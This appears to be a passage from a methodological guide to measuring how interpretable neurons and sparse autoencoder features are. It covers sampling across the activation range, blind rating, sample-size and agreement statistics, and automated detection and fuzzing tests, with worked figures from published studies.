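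Even if it is true, the argument has a gap. Weak activations are far more numerous, so they can have more effect in total than strong ones, although each has less. If effects are proportional to strength, the top interval of the invented feature accounts for only 5% of its total effect and the weakest interval for 49%.

Oikarinen and Weng measured this directly in ResNet-50. They set each neuron to zero, one neuron at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. (Loss is a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are.) They combined the two changes into one number for each photograph, its impact. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly they activated the neuron and calculated

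share of effect = (sum of |impact| over the top photographs) / (sum of |impact| over all photographs)

The absolute values mean that a change counts whether it makes the prediction better or worse. Averaged over neurons, the results were:

| Photographs included, strongest first | Share of effect, all layers | First layer | Last block of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
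| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

The figures partly support the reply to the critic. On average, a photograph in the top 100 has more than seven times the effect of a typical one. But together the top 100 account for only 1.5% of the neuron's effect, so a description based on them leaves nearly all of it unexplained. MILAN, one of the methods Oikarinen and Weng compare with their own, describes a neuron from only its top 15 images.

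These results don't transfer directly to SAE features. The percentages are shares of all photographs, but a feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, so its effect has to come from the small fraction on which it is active. SAEs may also have more noise in their weak activations than ordinary neurons do. Templeton and colleagues report that setting weak activations to zero can make a feature more specific without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error, which measures how much its output differs from the layer's original activations.

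That is useful evidence, but reconstruction error is a lenient test of weak activations because it squares them. If removing an activation of size m adds roughly m² to the error, the weakest interval of the invented feature accounts for only 16% of the total, compared with 49% when effects are proportional to strength. It would be more convincing to remove the activations below each of several thresholds and report how much the model's own predictions worsen. If the damage is small, researchers can adopt the threshold permanently and describe the remaining feature, which would be more specific and active less often. The LessWrong critic suggested hiding all activations below about half the maximum, but also asked how many tokens would then have any active feature left.

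When weak activations do matter, a better description may be more useful than a threshold. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its full range of activations. They tested each description by replacing the neuron's real activations with those predicted from the description and measuring how much the network's loss changed. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods. However, the descriptions are longer, with up to ten concepts, and Oikarinen and Weng note that people find neurons harder to understand once they look beyond the highest activations.

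### Inputs on which the feature is silent

All of these figures concern inputs that activate the feature. Measuring sensitivity also requires inputs that contain the concept but may not activate the feature. Random tokens that don't activate the feature are almost useless for this, because Arabic script is so rare in the training text that a sample of 20 would almost never include any. A few random inputs can still show a rater that the supposed concept isn't everywhere, but the researcher also has to search deliberately for text that contains the concept.

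The easiest way to find text about a concept is to search for an exact phrase. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests finding every occurrence of "Golden Gate Bridge" in a text collection and plotting the feature's activation on each. Templeton and colleagues ran a smaller check with the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. The feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every example they show. Those sentences are directly about the bridge, so the check doesn't show whether the feature misses passing or indirect references. Templeton and colleagues left a fuller measurement to later work because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and because a feature may represent something narrower than its description.

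Tian and colleagues avoided the second problem by not using descriptions. For each feature, they collected ten top activating texts and five other activating texts, sampled with a probability that depended on activation strength. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, and asked for ten similar texts. In early trials, adding an automatically written description to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because such descriptions were often too general.

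They found that about 6% of highly interpretable features activated on half of the new texts or fewer, but this result applies to a narrow group of features. They excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features remained, and they acknowledge that this filtering may favour simpler features. Two-thirds of the starting texts were top examples, so the method mostly measures sensitivity to the kind of text that activates a feature strongly. Ten texts are too few to judge one feature with confidence, because a feature that activates on 70% of suitable texts would still activate on five or fewer of its ten about 15% of the time.

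Sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with automated interpretability scores, so neither measure can replace the other. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature can displace a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra because an algebra feature activates instead. The Arabic feature's failure to activate on the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature activates, looks similar. This may not harm the model, but anyone using the general feature as a detector would need to include the specific ones too.

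### More than one text collection

Sampling the whole range can't correct for a text collection that is too narrow. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* gives the example of neuron 221 in the model's last layer, whose top sentences differed across three collections. In the Quora collection they were questions about the meaning of songs, in Wikipedia they began with dates, and in a set of novels they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Looking at only one of these collections could have led a researcher to a confident but wrong description of the neuron.

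The researchers tested how general this was by looking at the top ten sentences for randomly chosen neurons in four collections. Two annotators, who didn't know whether they were reading top sentences or random ones, both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only four of 29 random sets. However, the patterns changed across the four collections, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different ones. Random directions, which combine neurons in arbitrary proportions, looked just as meaningful as single neurons, with a pattern in 27 of 33 sets.

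This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, and sentences from each collection occupy their own region of its internal space. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, whether or not the direction represents anything. In 62% of the comparisons between two collections, the top ten activations in one were all weaker than the top ten in the other, so a neuron's top sentences in one collection may fall in the middle of its true range.

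The study used BERT's representations of whole sentences. An SAE feature that is inactive on most text may be less prone to this illusion, but checking takes little work. The researchers recommend testing on several collections of text. For a whole-range display, that means using the same interval boundaries for each collection, so that a given activation is classed as equally strong in all of them.

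The shares and specificity figures also need recalculating for each collection, because specificity depends on how common the concept is. Suppose the invented feature behaves as before, but the concept is ten times as common relative to everything else that activates the feature. There are now 290 activations with the concept for every 71 without it, instead of 29, and the specificity over all activations rises from 29% to 80%. A monitor tested on text full of the dangerous subject would look much more accurate than it would be in ordinary use.

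## Having people rate features blind

Many features are borderline, even when a study picks them at random and shows their whole activation range. Raters who know which method produced a borderline feature may rate it more generously if they hope that method will win. Blinding is meant to prevent this by hiding which method produced each feature.

### Setting up a blind rating

One person has to know the source of every unit, and that person should not rate any. The steps are:

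1. Write down the question, the rating standard, the time limit, the number of units and the planned analysis, and post them publicly before anyone rates anything.
2. Draw units at random from each model, method or layer, and replace their names with random codes.
3. Show every unit in the same format, with the same number of inputs and with activations scaled to the unit's own maximum.
4. Mix the units together and shuffle them separately for each rater.
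5. Let the raters practise on units outside the sample until they apply the standard in the same way.
6. Give each rater an equal share of units from every source, plus a common set that all of them rate alone.
7. Ask for a written explanation of each unit, and a guess at its source after the rating.
8. Collect all the ratings before revealing the sources, then run the planned analysis.

Shuffling matters because raters get tired and their standards drift. If they rate all the neurons in the morning and all the features in the afternoon, a change in their standards will look like a difference between neurons and features. Giving each rater the same share of every method's units guards against differences between raters. Suppose one rater passes 40% of units and another passes 60%, whichever method the units come from. If the stricter rater judges two-thirds of the units from method A and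 one-third of those from method B, A will score 47% and B 53%, although the methods are equally good.

Fixing the analysis in advance keeps the results from influencing it. For example, if raters can answer "yes", "maybe" or "no", the researchers have to decide whether "maybe" counts as a pass. They may also have to decide whether to drop units that a rater skipped, or which layers to combine.

Authors often do the rating themselves. They have practice at spotting obscure patterns, but they also have the most to gain from a good result. Blinding protects comparisons between sources but not absolute rates, because an author who judges every unit generously will raise the interpretability rate for all sources alike. Kissane and colleagues reported that 80% of features in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, but this figure depended on the standard that two of the authors applied. The two inspected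 each feature together, so there are no separate judgements to compare.

Outside raters have less stake in the results than the researchers do, but they may miss more of the patterns in a feature's activations. Marks and colleagues also had their recruits describe each feature and score the complexity of its meaning. The complexity score helps because a method that learned only simple features, such as ones for single words, could get high interpretability ratings without being very useful.

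### The SoLU study

Researchers at Anthropic followed several of these steps in a study that they later came to distrust. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested whether a change to a language model's design makes its neurons easier to interpret. They changed the activation function, which is the step that turns each neuron's input into its activation. Their replacement, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, is

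SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. The softmax converts these inputs into shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs taking nearly all of the total. Strong inputs therefore suppress weak ones, so that (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal spread evenly over several neurons also shrinks, from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The aim was to encourage the model to give each concept a neuron of its own.

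On its own, SoLU made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by following SoLU with a layer norm, which rescales all the values in a layer.

They compared ordinary and SoLU models at five sizes, with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size they drew 60 random neurons from each model. They added 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra layer norm but not SoLU, for a total of 660.

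Three of the authors rated the neurons in random order, without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron was strongly active. Darker highlighting marked higher activations. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. At that pace, rating 660 neurons takes 11 to 22 hours.

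In the models with up to 40 layers, raters judged about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. The model with only the extra layer norm scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so the layer norm may account for some of the improvement. With 60 neurons, though, the result is too imprecise to distinguish that model from either of the others.

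For two independent samples of n₁ and n₂ units, with observed rates p₁ and p₂, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96·√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

If the rates are 35% and 60% and each group has 60 neurons, the square root is 0.088, so the margin is about 17 percentage points.

| Comparison | Neurons per group | Ordinary | SoLU | Difference in points | 95% interval |
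|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical size up to 40 layers | 60 | 35% | 60% | 25 | 8 to 42 |
| All four sizes up to 40 layers | 240 | 35% | 60% | 25 | 16 to 34 |
| 64 layers | 60 | 33% | 42% | 9 | −8 to 26 |

The improvement up to 40 layers is too large and too consistent to be chance. At 64 layers the interval includes zero, and the observed gap is about five neurons out of 60.

It is uncertain whether SoLU helps less in the largest model, though Elhage and colleagues write that its benefit weakens substantially there. The gain is 16 points smaller than in the other models, but the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −3 to 35. The share of SoLU neurons judged interpretable did clearly fall, from about 60% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes. Rating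 a random subset again, still blind but with ten minutes for each neuron, would be an easy way to test this.

### How many units a comparison needs

The same arithmetic gives the sample size to plan for. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the true difference is as large as they expect, they have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of units needed in each group is about

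n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| True rates | Units per group |
|---|---|
| 35% and 60% | 59 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 33% and 42% | about 450 |
| 80% and 85% | about 900 |

Sixty neurons per group was just enough to detect the difference that Elhage and colleagues found in the smaller models, but far too few to test the gap at 64 layers. If the true rates are 50% and 60%, a study with groups of 60 has only about a 20% chance of detecting the difference.

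Rating large samples is slow but feasible. Two groups of 385 would take about 26 hours to rate at two minutes per unit, which is a few days' work for one person or a day for a small team. Researchers who can't do this can still publish a smaller study, provided that they report the confidence interval and don't treat an inconclusive result as a negative one.

### When raters disagree

The three SoLU raters agreed on the direction of the effect but not on its size. One passed about 20% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons, while the other two passed about 40% and 60%. After unblinding the data and talking it over, Elhage and colleagues concluded that the first rater had applied a stricter standard and been less willing to ignore weak activations. They were reluctant to infer that stricter raters would always find a larger effect.

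The stricter rater's extra failures were all among the ordinary neurons, though a stricter rater would normally fail more SoLU neurons too. This may be because SoLU suppresses small values, leaving fewer stray weak activations for a strict rater to object to.

Having raters judge some of the same units shows whether they differ in their standards or simply saw different units. The obvious measure is the percentage of units on which two raters agree, but this can be high by chance if nearly all units pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

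κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In each of two invented examples, two raters judge the same 60 units and disagree on 12, with the disagreements split evenly between the raters.

| | Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
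|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 30 | 18 | 12 | 80% | 52% | 0.58 |
| Second pair | 48 | 0 | 12 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

Both pairs of raters agree on 80% of units, but the second pair never agree on which units are unclear, so a reader can't use their ratings to identify the unclear ones. Even the first pair's kappa is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.79.

*C2R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, reports how well the language model GPT-5-mini can replace human judges. The model matched them 97.3% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no judgements, they are consistent with about 5% of the answers falling in the rarer category. Two judges who answered independently in those proportions would match about 90% of the time.

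If one rater always scores features a point lower than another on a five-point scale, their scores correlate perfectly even though the two never give the same score. A paper that uses a scale should therefore report each rater's average as well as the correlation.

Low agreement between raters makes a difference between groups harder to detect, even when the errors favour neither group. If raters give the wrong answer for one unit in five, at random, true rates of 35% and 60% will appear as 41% and 56%, and the 25-point difference will shrink to 15. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 170 units per group instead of 59. Clearer standards and practice sessions can therefore save a lot of rating time.

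### Random, blind and still misleading

In a caveat added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about their measure. The top examples can only show whether a neuron is monosemantic when it activates strongly. They had hoped this would be a good indication of whether the neuron is monosemantic in general, but later experiments made them doubt it, especially when researchers try to make the strong activations cleaner. They now consider the measure a poor guide for designing models with monosemantic neurons.

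SoLU's design helps explain the problem. Suppose a concept gives four neurons an input of 1 each. SoLU cuts each input to a quarter, and the layer norm can then scale them back up, so later parts of the model can still use the concept. The raters saw only the examples that activated each neuron most strongly before the layer norm, where this concept's values were small, so they would probably never have seen it. Elhage and colleagues had warned in the original paper that SoLU might be making some concepts easier to find by hiding others.

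The raters did not know which neurons came from SoLU models, but the display left out weak activations, where a SoLU model might represent its less tidy concepts. Random sampling and blinding could not correct for this omission. A fairer test would have shown the whole activation range, along with texts that fit the proposed rule but don't activate the neuron. The raters saw such texts only when they happened to occur in the same snippet as a strong activation, so a neuron that responded to only some cases of a pattern could easily pass as interpretable.

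Anthropic researchers later stopped trying to prevent polysemantic neurons through model design. Bricken and colleagues report that neurons remained polysemantic even in models that allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. They turned to SAEs instead and changed how they rated the results.

### The rubric in *Towards Monosemanticity*

Bricken and colleagues had one rater, Adam Jermyn, an author of the paper who had helped write the rubric. He scored the 412 intervals described earlier, from 162 units, without knowing whether each unit was a feature or a neuron.

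He first formed an interpretation from the unit's activations in all intervals and from the tokens that it makes more likely to come next. He then gave points for five things:

| What the rater scored | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens the unit makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separated in size from the effects on those that do | 0–1 |
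| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The points add up to 15, but the maximum score is 14 because the fourth item doesn't apply when all the tokens in the third item fit.

The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. A zero means Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented. Bricken and colleagues say that, "very subjectively", they found features that scored above 8 quite interpretable.

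A detailed rubric shows readers how raters award points, but the total can hide weaknesses. A rater might describe a unit as responding to "formal writing" and give it 2 points for confidence, 5 for the highlighted tokens, 2 for the predicted tokens, 1 for separation and 0 for specificity. The total of 10 is above the informal threshold, although the description is too vague to be much use. Publishing the score for each item would let readers see the lack of specificity.

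The number of intervals also overstates the effective sample size. Intervals from the same unit share an interpretation, so their scores are likely to be similar. If the scores of two intervals from one unit correlate at 0.8, then 412 intervals carry about as much information as 184 independent ones. And because the intervals had equal widths, the median doesn't describe a feature's typical activation.

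None of this comes close to explaining a gap between 12 and 0 on a 14-point scale. The result is strong evidence that these features are easier to interpret than the neurons, at least by Jermyn's standards. He was the only rater, so the ratings don't show whether others would have given similar scores.

### Cues in the display

A rater may be able to tell whether a unit is a feature or a neuron even when its name is hidden. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied had only 512 neurons, so any higher index number must belong to a feature. The number is easy to remove, but the pattern of activations is harder to disguise. In the random text they used for automated scoring, an average of 88% of a feature's activations were zero, compared with 54% of a neuron's.

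Suppose a display shows a unit's activations on ten unrelated tokens, and every unit matches these averages. A rater who guesses "feature" whenever at least eight of the ten are zero will be correct about 90% of the time. Bricken and colleagues don't suggest that Jermyn did this, but someone who works with SAEs every day might recognise the pattern without trying. A rater who suspects that a unit is a neuron may also give up on it sooner. The SoLU raters might also have noticed that some neurons had fewer weak activations.

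Showing only active tokens would remove this cue, but it would also remove evidence the rater needs to judge specificity and sensitivity. The text can also be a cue. Elhage and colleagues found that early-layer neurons in their larger models often respond to words split across several tokens, so a rater who knows this could guess the layer.

Asking raters to guess whether each unit is a feature or a neuron can show that the blinding may have failed. If half of 100 units are features, random guessing would produce 60 or more correct answers less than 3% of the time. However, raters may also do better than chance because features are clearer than neurons and they guess "feature" whenever a unit makes sense. A better check is to show the displays to someone else with the text blanked out and only the highlighting left. If that person can still tell features from neurons, something other than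 the meaning of the text is revealing the source.

### Blind comparisons of SAE designs

Comparing two kinds of SAE avoids some of these problems because their units look more alike. But the differences tend to be smaller, so detecting them requires larger samples.

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested a design that uses separate calculations for whether a feature is active and how strongly. Standard SAEs use one calculation for both, which tends to make them underestimate activations. The researchers wanted to know whether fixing this underestimation affects interpretability.

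They trained both kinds of SAE on two open models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, at several layers. In each layer they used three sites: the output of the attention component, the output of the MLP (the component that contains the neurons) and the residual stream, which carries the sum of what the components have added. Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia, and seven judged 192 from Gemma. The raters saw the features in random order without knowing the SAE, site or layer. The exception was the Gemma attention features, which they rated separately because of a technical problem, so they knew the site. They judged whether each feature was interpretable by answering "yes", "maybe" or "no", based mainly on its strongest examples.

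Rajamanoharan and colleagues matched each Gated feature with a standard one from the same model, layer and site, judged by the same rater. This controls for differences in strictness, because a strict rater lowers both scores in a pair. They counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2.

| Features compared | Average advantage of Gated SAEs (0–2 scale) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 |
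| MLP outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 |
| Attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 |

An advantage of 0.13 is equivalent to 13 features in every 100 moving up one step, for example from "maybe" to "yes". The one-sided p-value was 0.060, and a 95% interval would extend slightly below zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated features are at least comparable to standard ones, but could not say definitively that Gated features are more interpretable. That is a fair reading, since the interval includes only small disadvantages for Gated features.

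The result for MLP outputs is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.003. Testing three sites makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance, but multiplying this one by three to correct for that still leaves it below 0.01. The analysis also gives weak evidence that the raters differed in their judgements, but no two raters judged the same feature, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed.

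The follow-up paper, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), compared three SAE designs on the model Gemma 2 9B: Gated SAEs; TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token; and the new JumpReLU SAEs, in which a feature stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, for 405 ratings in total, or 135 per design. This time they saw examples from the whole activation range and judged whether each feature was mostly monosemantic.

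The three designs received similar ratings, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe them as similarly interpretable. They give confidence intervals for the share of each answer within a design but don't estimate the differences between designs. If raters had answered "yes" for half of the features from each of two designs, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −12 to 12 points. A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 17 points or more, such as 50% against 67%. Each rater had judged one feature from every SAE, so the paired method from the Gated study could have estimated the differences directly, perhaps with narrower intervals.

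### Why no difference found is not proof of equality

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that two designs are equal, or only that the sample was too small. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates how weak such a result can be. To test an SAE design with fewer learned values, the study had two language models rate 25 features from each of two versions of it and 25 from a standard SAE. The language models saw anonymous codes instead of names, and the three samples had the same mix of rare and common features. The two language models' scores correlated at 0.74.

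The judges could name a concept for 100% of the standard SAE's features, 96% of the larger version's and 84% of the smaller version's. The paper calls the larger version "statistically indistinguishable" from the standard SAE. But with 25 features per group, even the gap between 100% and 84% isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.11 by Fisher's exact test). The test can't reliably detect a 16-point gap, so it provides little assurance that a 4-point gap is harmless.

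To show that two designs are equivalent, researchers have to decide the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin. They can claim equivalence if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. A 90% interval keeps the risk of wrongly claiming equivalence at 5%. For the Gated SAE study, the interval from 0 to 0.26 would pass with a margin of 0.3 but fail with a margin of 0.2. Because the choice of margin would decide the result, researchers have to make it before collecting the ratings.

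Showing equivalence usually takes more units than finding a difference. If two designs both have a true rate of 50%, a study needs about 430 units from each to have an 80% chance of showing that their rates differ by less than 10 percentage points. A margin of 5 points would take about 1,700 from each.

### How much blinding changes the ratings

Elhage and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues and both SAE design studies used blind raters, but none of them had raters judge the same units with the sources visible. Their results therefore can't show how much the blinding changed the ratings.

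Medical research gives some idea of how much blinding could matter. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, compares trials whose assessors didn't know which treatment each patient had received with trials whose assessors did know or whose blinding was unclear. For yes-or-no outcomes that depend on opinion, trials without clear blinding exaggerated the benefits of treatment. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment, was 0.64 times as large as in blinded trials (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). When studies combined subjective and objective outcomes, blinding made almost no difference (the odds ratio was 1.01 times as large).

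Judging whether a feature is interpretable is a subjective yes-or-no decision, so the first figure is more relevant. If two SAE designs each had a true interpretability rate of 50%, a bias of the same size in favour of one would raise its measured rate to about 61% (51% to 70% using the ends of the interval). That is as large as many of the differences SAE researchers hope to detect. This is only a rough guide, because the figure comes from a single study of medical trials, and rating features may be more or less open to bias than assessing patients.

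*The impact of blinding on trial results*, another systematic review, concludes from comparisons within the same trials that failing to blind assessors probably leads trials to overestimate benefits. It rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no method of analysis can reliably remove such bias once it has entered the data.

Researchers could measure how much a method's label affects ratings by randomly labelling units as coming from a "new" or an "old" method, then telling the raters afterwards that the labels were random. Any difference in pass rates beyond chance would come from the labels, since the units in the two groups would be alike on average. Detecting a shift in the pass rate from 50% to 61% with 80% power would require about 320 ratings under each label.

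## Tests with a correct answer, for human and machine raters

Blind raters still give opinions, which depend on how strict they are. Researchers can rely less on opinion by giving raters a task with a correct answer, such as telling inputs that activate a unit from inputs that don't. Wanting a feature to be clear can lead a rater to call it clear, but it won't help them identify which inputs activate it.

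### One trial and its score

A simple version of the task has four steps:

1. Show the rater several inputs that activate the unit, as references.
2. Add two new inputs in random order, one that activates the unit and one that doesn't.
3. Ask which of the two activates it, and mark the answer against the recorded activations.
4. Repeat with new inputs, and report the share of correct answers.

Someone who guesses will be right half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five, so an accuracy means little without its chance level. If raters either know the answer or guess blindly, the share of trials in which they know it is

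(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

After adjustment for chance, an accuracy of 80% with two options becomes 60%, and 64% with five options becomes 55%. The gap between the two results shrinks from 16 percentage points to 5.

The number of trials limits what the test can show about a single unit. This table gives the fewest correct answers that a guesser would reach less than 5% of the time:

| Trials for one unit | Two options | Five options |
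|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 30 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 32 | 16 |

With only ten trials and two options, a unit that a rater understands fairly well could easily fall short of nine.

### Larger vision networks are no easier to interpret

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used a two-option test to compare nine image-recognition networks. One reason to expect larger networks to be easier to interpret is that they have more units, so they might not need to pack several concepts into each. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

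Crowd workers did the same task as Borowski and colleagues' participants, with nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating images as references. Each worker completed 40 trials, mixed with five obvious ones to catch inattentive workers. About 30 people judged each unit. The researchers picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, so the averages give each layer equal weight, however many units it has.

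The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, but only 76,000 passed all the quality checks. Although some of the rejected responses came from people who had taken part more than once, anyone planning a similar study should expect to discard a large share of the data.

With photographs as references, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and networks that were larger or trained on more data did not score better overall. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

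The 80% applies to an easy version of the test, in which the two new photographs were among the most and least activating in the collection. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs. Accuracy fell sharply even when the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, where only 1% of photographs activated the unit more. With synthetic reference images, accuracy fell almost to chance. Units with high accuracy on the easy version did not reliably have high accuracy on the harder ones.

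Using a test with a correct answer therefore doesn't avoid the problem with top-activating examples. A paper that reports accuracy on such a test needs to report which part of the activation range the inputs came from.

Human tests are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At that rate, testing the nearly 12 million live features in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained would cost more than $40 million.

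### Testing a description on well-chosen inputs

Researchers can also test a written description of a unit by asking people whether each input contains the described concept, without showing them the activations, and then correlating their answers with the activations. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes that earlier human studies compared descriptions only with the most strongly activating inputs, and proposes an affordable way to test them across all inputs.

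Most concepts are rare, which makes them difficult to test with random samples. Suppose 100 of 100,000 photographs show a lighthouse. A random sample of 200 would contain no lighthouses about 82% of the time, so raters could spend hours on it without learning whether a supposed lighthouse neuron responds to lighthouses.

Importance sampling means drawing the informative inputs more often, then weighting the answers to correct for it. Suppose an image-recognition model flags 1,000 of 100,000 photographs as likely lighthouses, and 90 of the flagged ones are. A researcher randomly draws 100 flagged photographs and 100 others. Each flagged photograph in the sample counts as 10, and each of the others counts as 990. The sample will contain about nine flagged lighthouses, which gives an estimate of about 90 in the collection.

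In the study, a model that matches images with text estimated how likely each image was to contain the concept. The researchers favoured images for which both this estimate and the neuron's activation were high, but mixed in some uniform sampling so that every image could appear. The 2025 version of the paper reports that this cost about a thirtieth as much as uniform sampling. The version published in 2026, *Beyond Top Activations*, reports a roughly 13-fold reduction in inputs.

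The saving depends on how well the guiding model recognises the concept. When it was almost perfect, the average error in the estimated correlation fell from 68% with uniform sampling to 9%, but the error hardly changed when the model did little better than chance. This is because examples the model misses can get a large weight. In the lighthouse example, a missed lighthouse counts as 990 lighthouses if it turns up among the other 100 photographs.

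Crowd workers also make mistakes, so the researchers combined several ratings of each image using Bayes' rule. If every rater has the same error rate e, the calculation is

odds that the concept is present = prior odds × ((1 − e)/e)^(yes answers − no answers)

Suppose the concept is present in 5% of the images and raters are wrong 20% of the time. If two of three raters answer yes, a majority vote counts the concept as present, but the probability that it is present is only 17%. If all three answer yes, the probability is 77%. The 2025 version reports that this method needs about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

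The choice of method affects the scores as well as the cost. The best of five description methods, each limited to one concept per neuron, had average correlations of about 0.10 to 0.25, depending on the network and how the researchers combined the ratings. The methods' ranking was more stable than their scores, so the study is better evidence about which method works best than about how much of a neuron's behaviour its description captures.

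### Detection and fuzzing

Language models can replace human raters at a much larger scale. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced two tests, called detection and fuzzing, and released the code for them. Their procedure for SAE features is:

1. Record each feature's activations on 10 million tokens of text.
2. Show a language model 40 short texts that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description.
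3. Draw 100 activating texts, ten from each decile of the feature's activations, and 100 texts that don't activate it.
4. For detection, give a language model the description and five texts at a time, and ask which texts fit.
5. For fuzzing, highlight some tokens in each text, and ask whether the description fits the highlighted tokens.

Deciles are ten groups with equal numbers of activations, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both tests. In one set of experiments on Gemma 2 9B, descriptions assigned to features at random had a median score of 0.51, and descriptions of features from an untrained SAE scored only slightly higher. The proper descriptions scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection.

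Paulo and colleagues estimate that with Llama 3.1 70B, fuzzing would cost $676 and detection $588 for 100,000 features. Simulation, which OpenAI used for GPT-2's neurons, has a model predict the activation on every token and would cost at least $3,600. At these prices, fuzzing 12 million features would cost about $81,000, far less than human testing.

Testing across deciles can reveal when a description is too narrow. For one feature, a description based on the top examples was about buffers that separate or protect things, and it scored 0.74 on detection. A description based on examples from the whole activation range also included words like "buff" and the name "Buffy", and it scored 0.93. A test using only strong activations would probably have missed this difference.

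More varied examples don't always help. For a feature related to food and leftovers, a description based on the top examples scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. A description based on examples from the whole activation range was a vague one about prepositions and possession, and it scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing.

### How a high score can mislead

Detection and fuzzing can give opposite results for the same description. Paulo and colleagues found a feature whose description, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. The scoring model could match the description to a highlighted "is", but without the highlighting, the description was too vague to identify the right texts, so a paper that reported only the fuzzing score would make it look excellent.

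Both tests are also easier when the non-activating texts are random, because random texts rarely contain anything similar to what activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues suggest instead using texts that activate similar features, which would make it harder for an overly broad description to score well.

The equal mix of activating and non-activating texts can also make a description look more useful than it is. Suppose a scoring model uses a description to pick out 90% of the texts that activate a feature, and wrongly picks 10% of the others. Its accuracy on the test is 90%. But if only one text in 1,000 activates the feature in ordinary use, fewer than 1% of the texts it picks there will activate the feature. Readers can work this out only if the paper reports the error rate for each kind of text and how often the feature is active.

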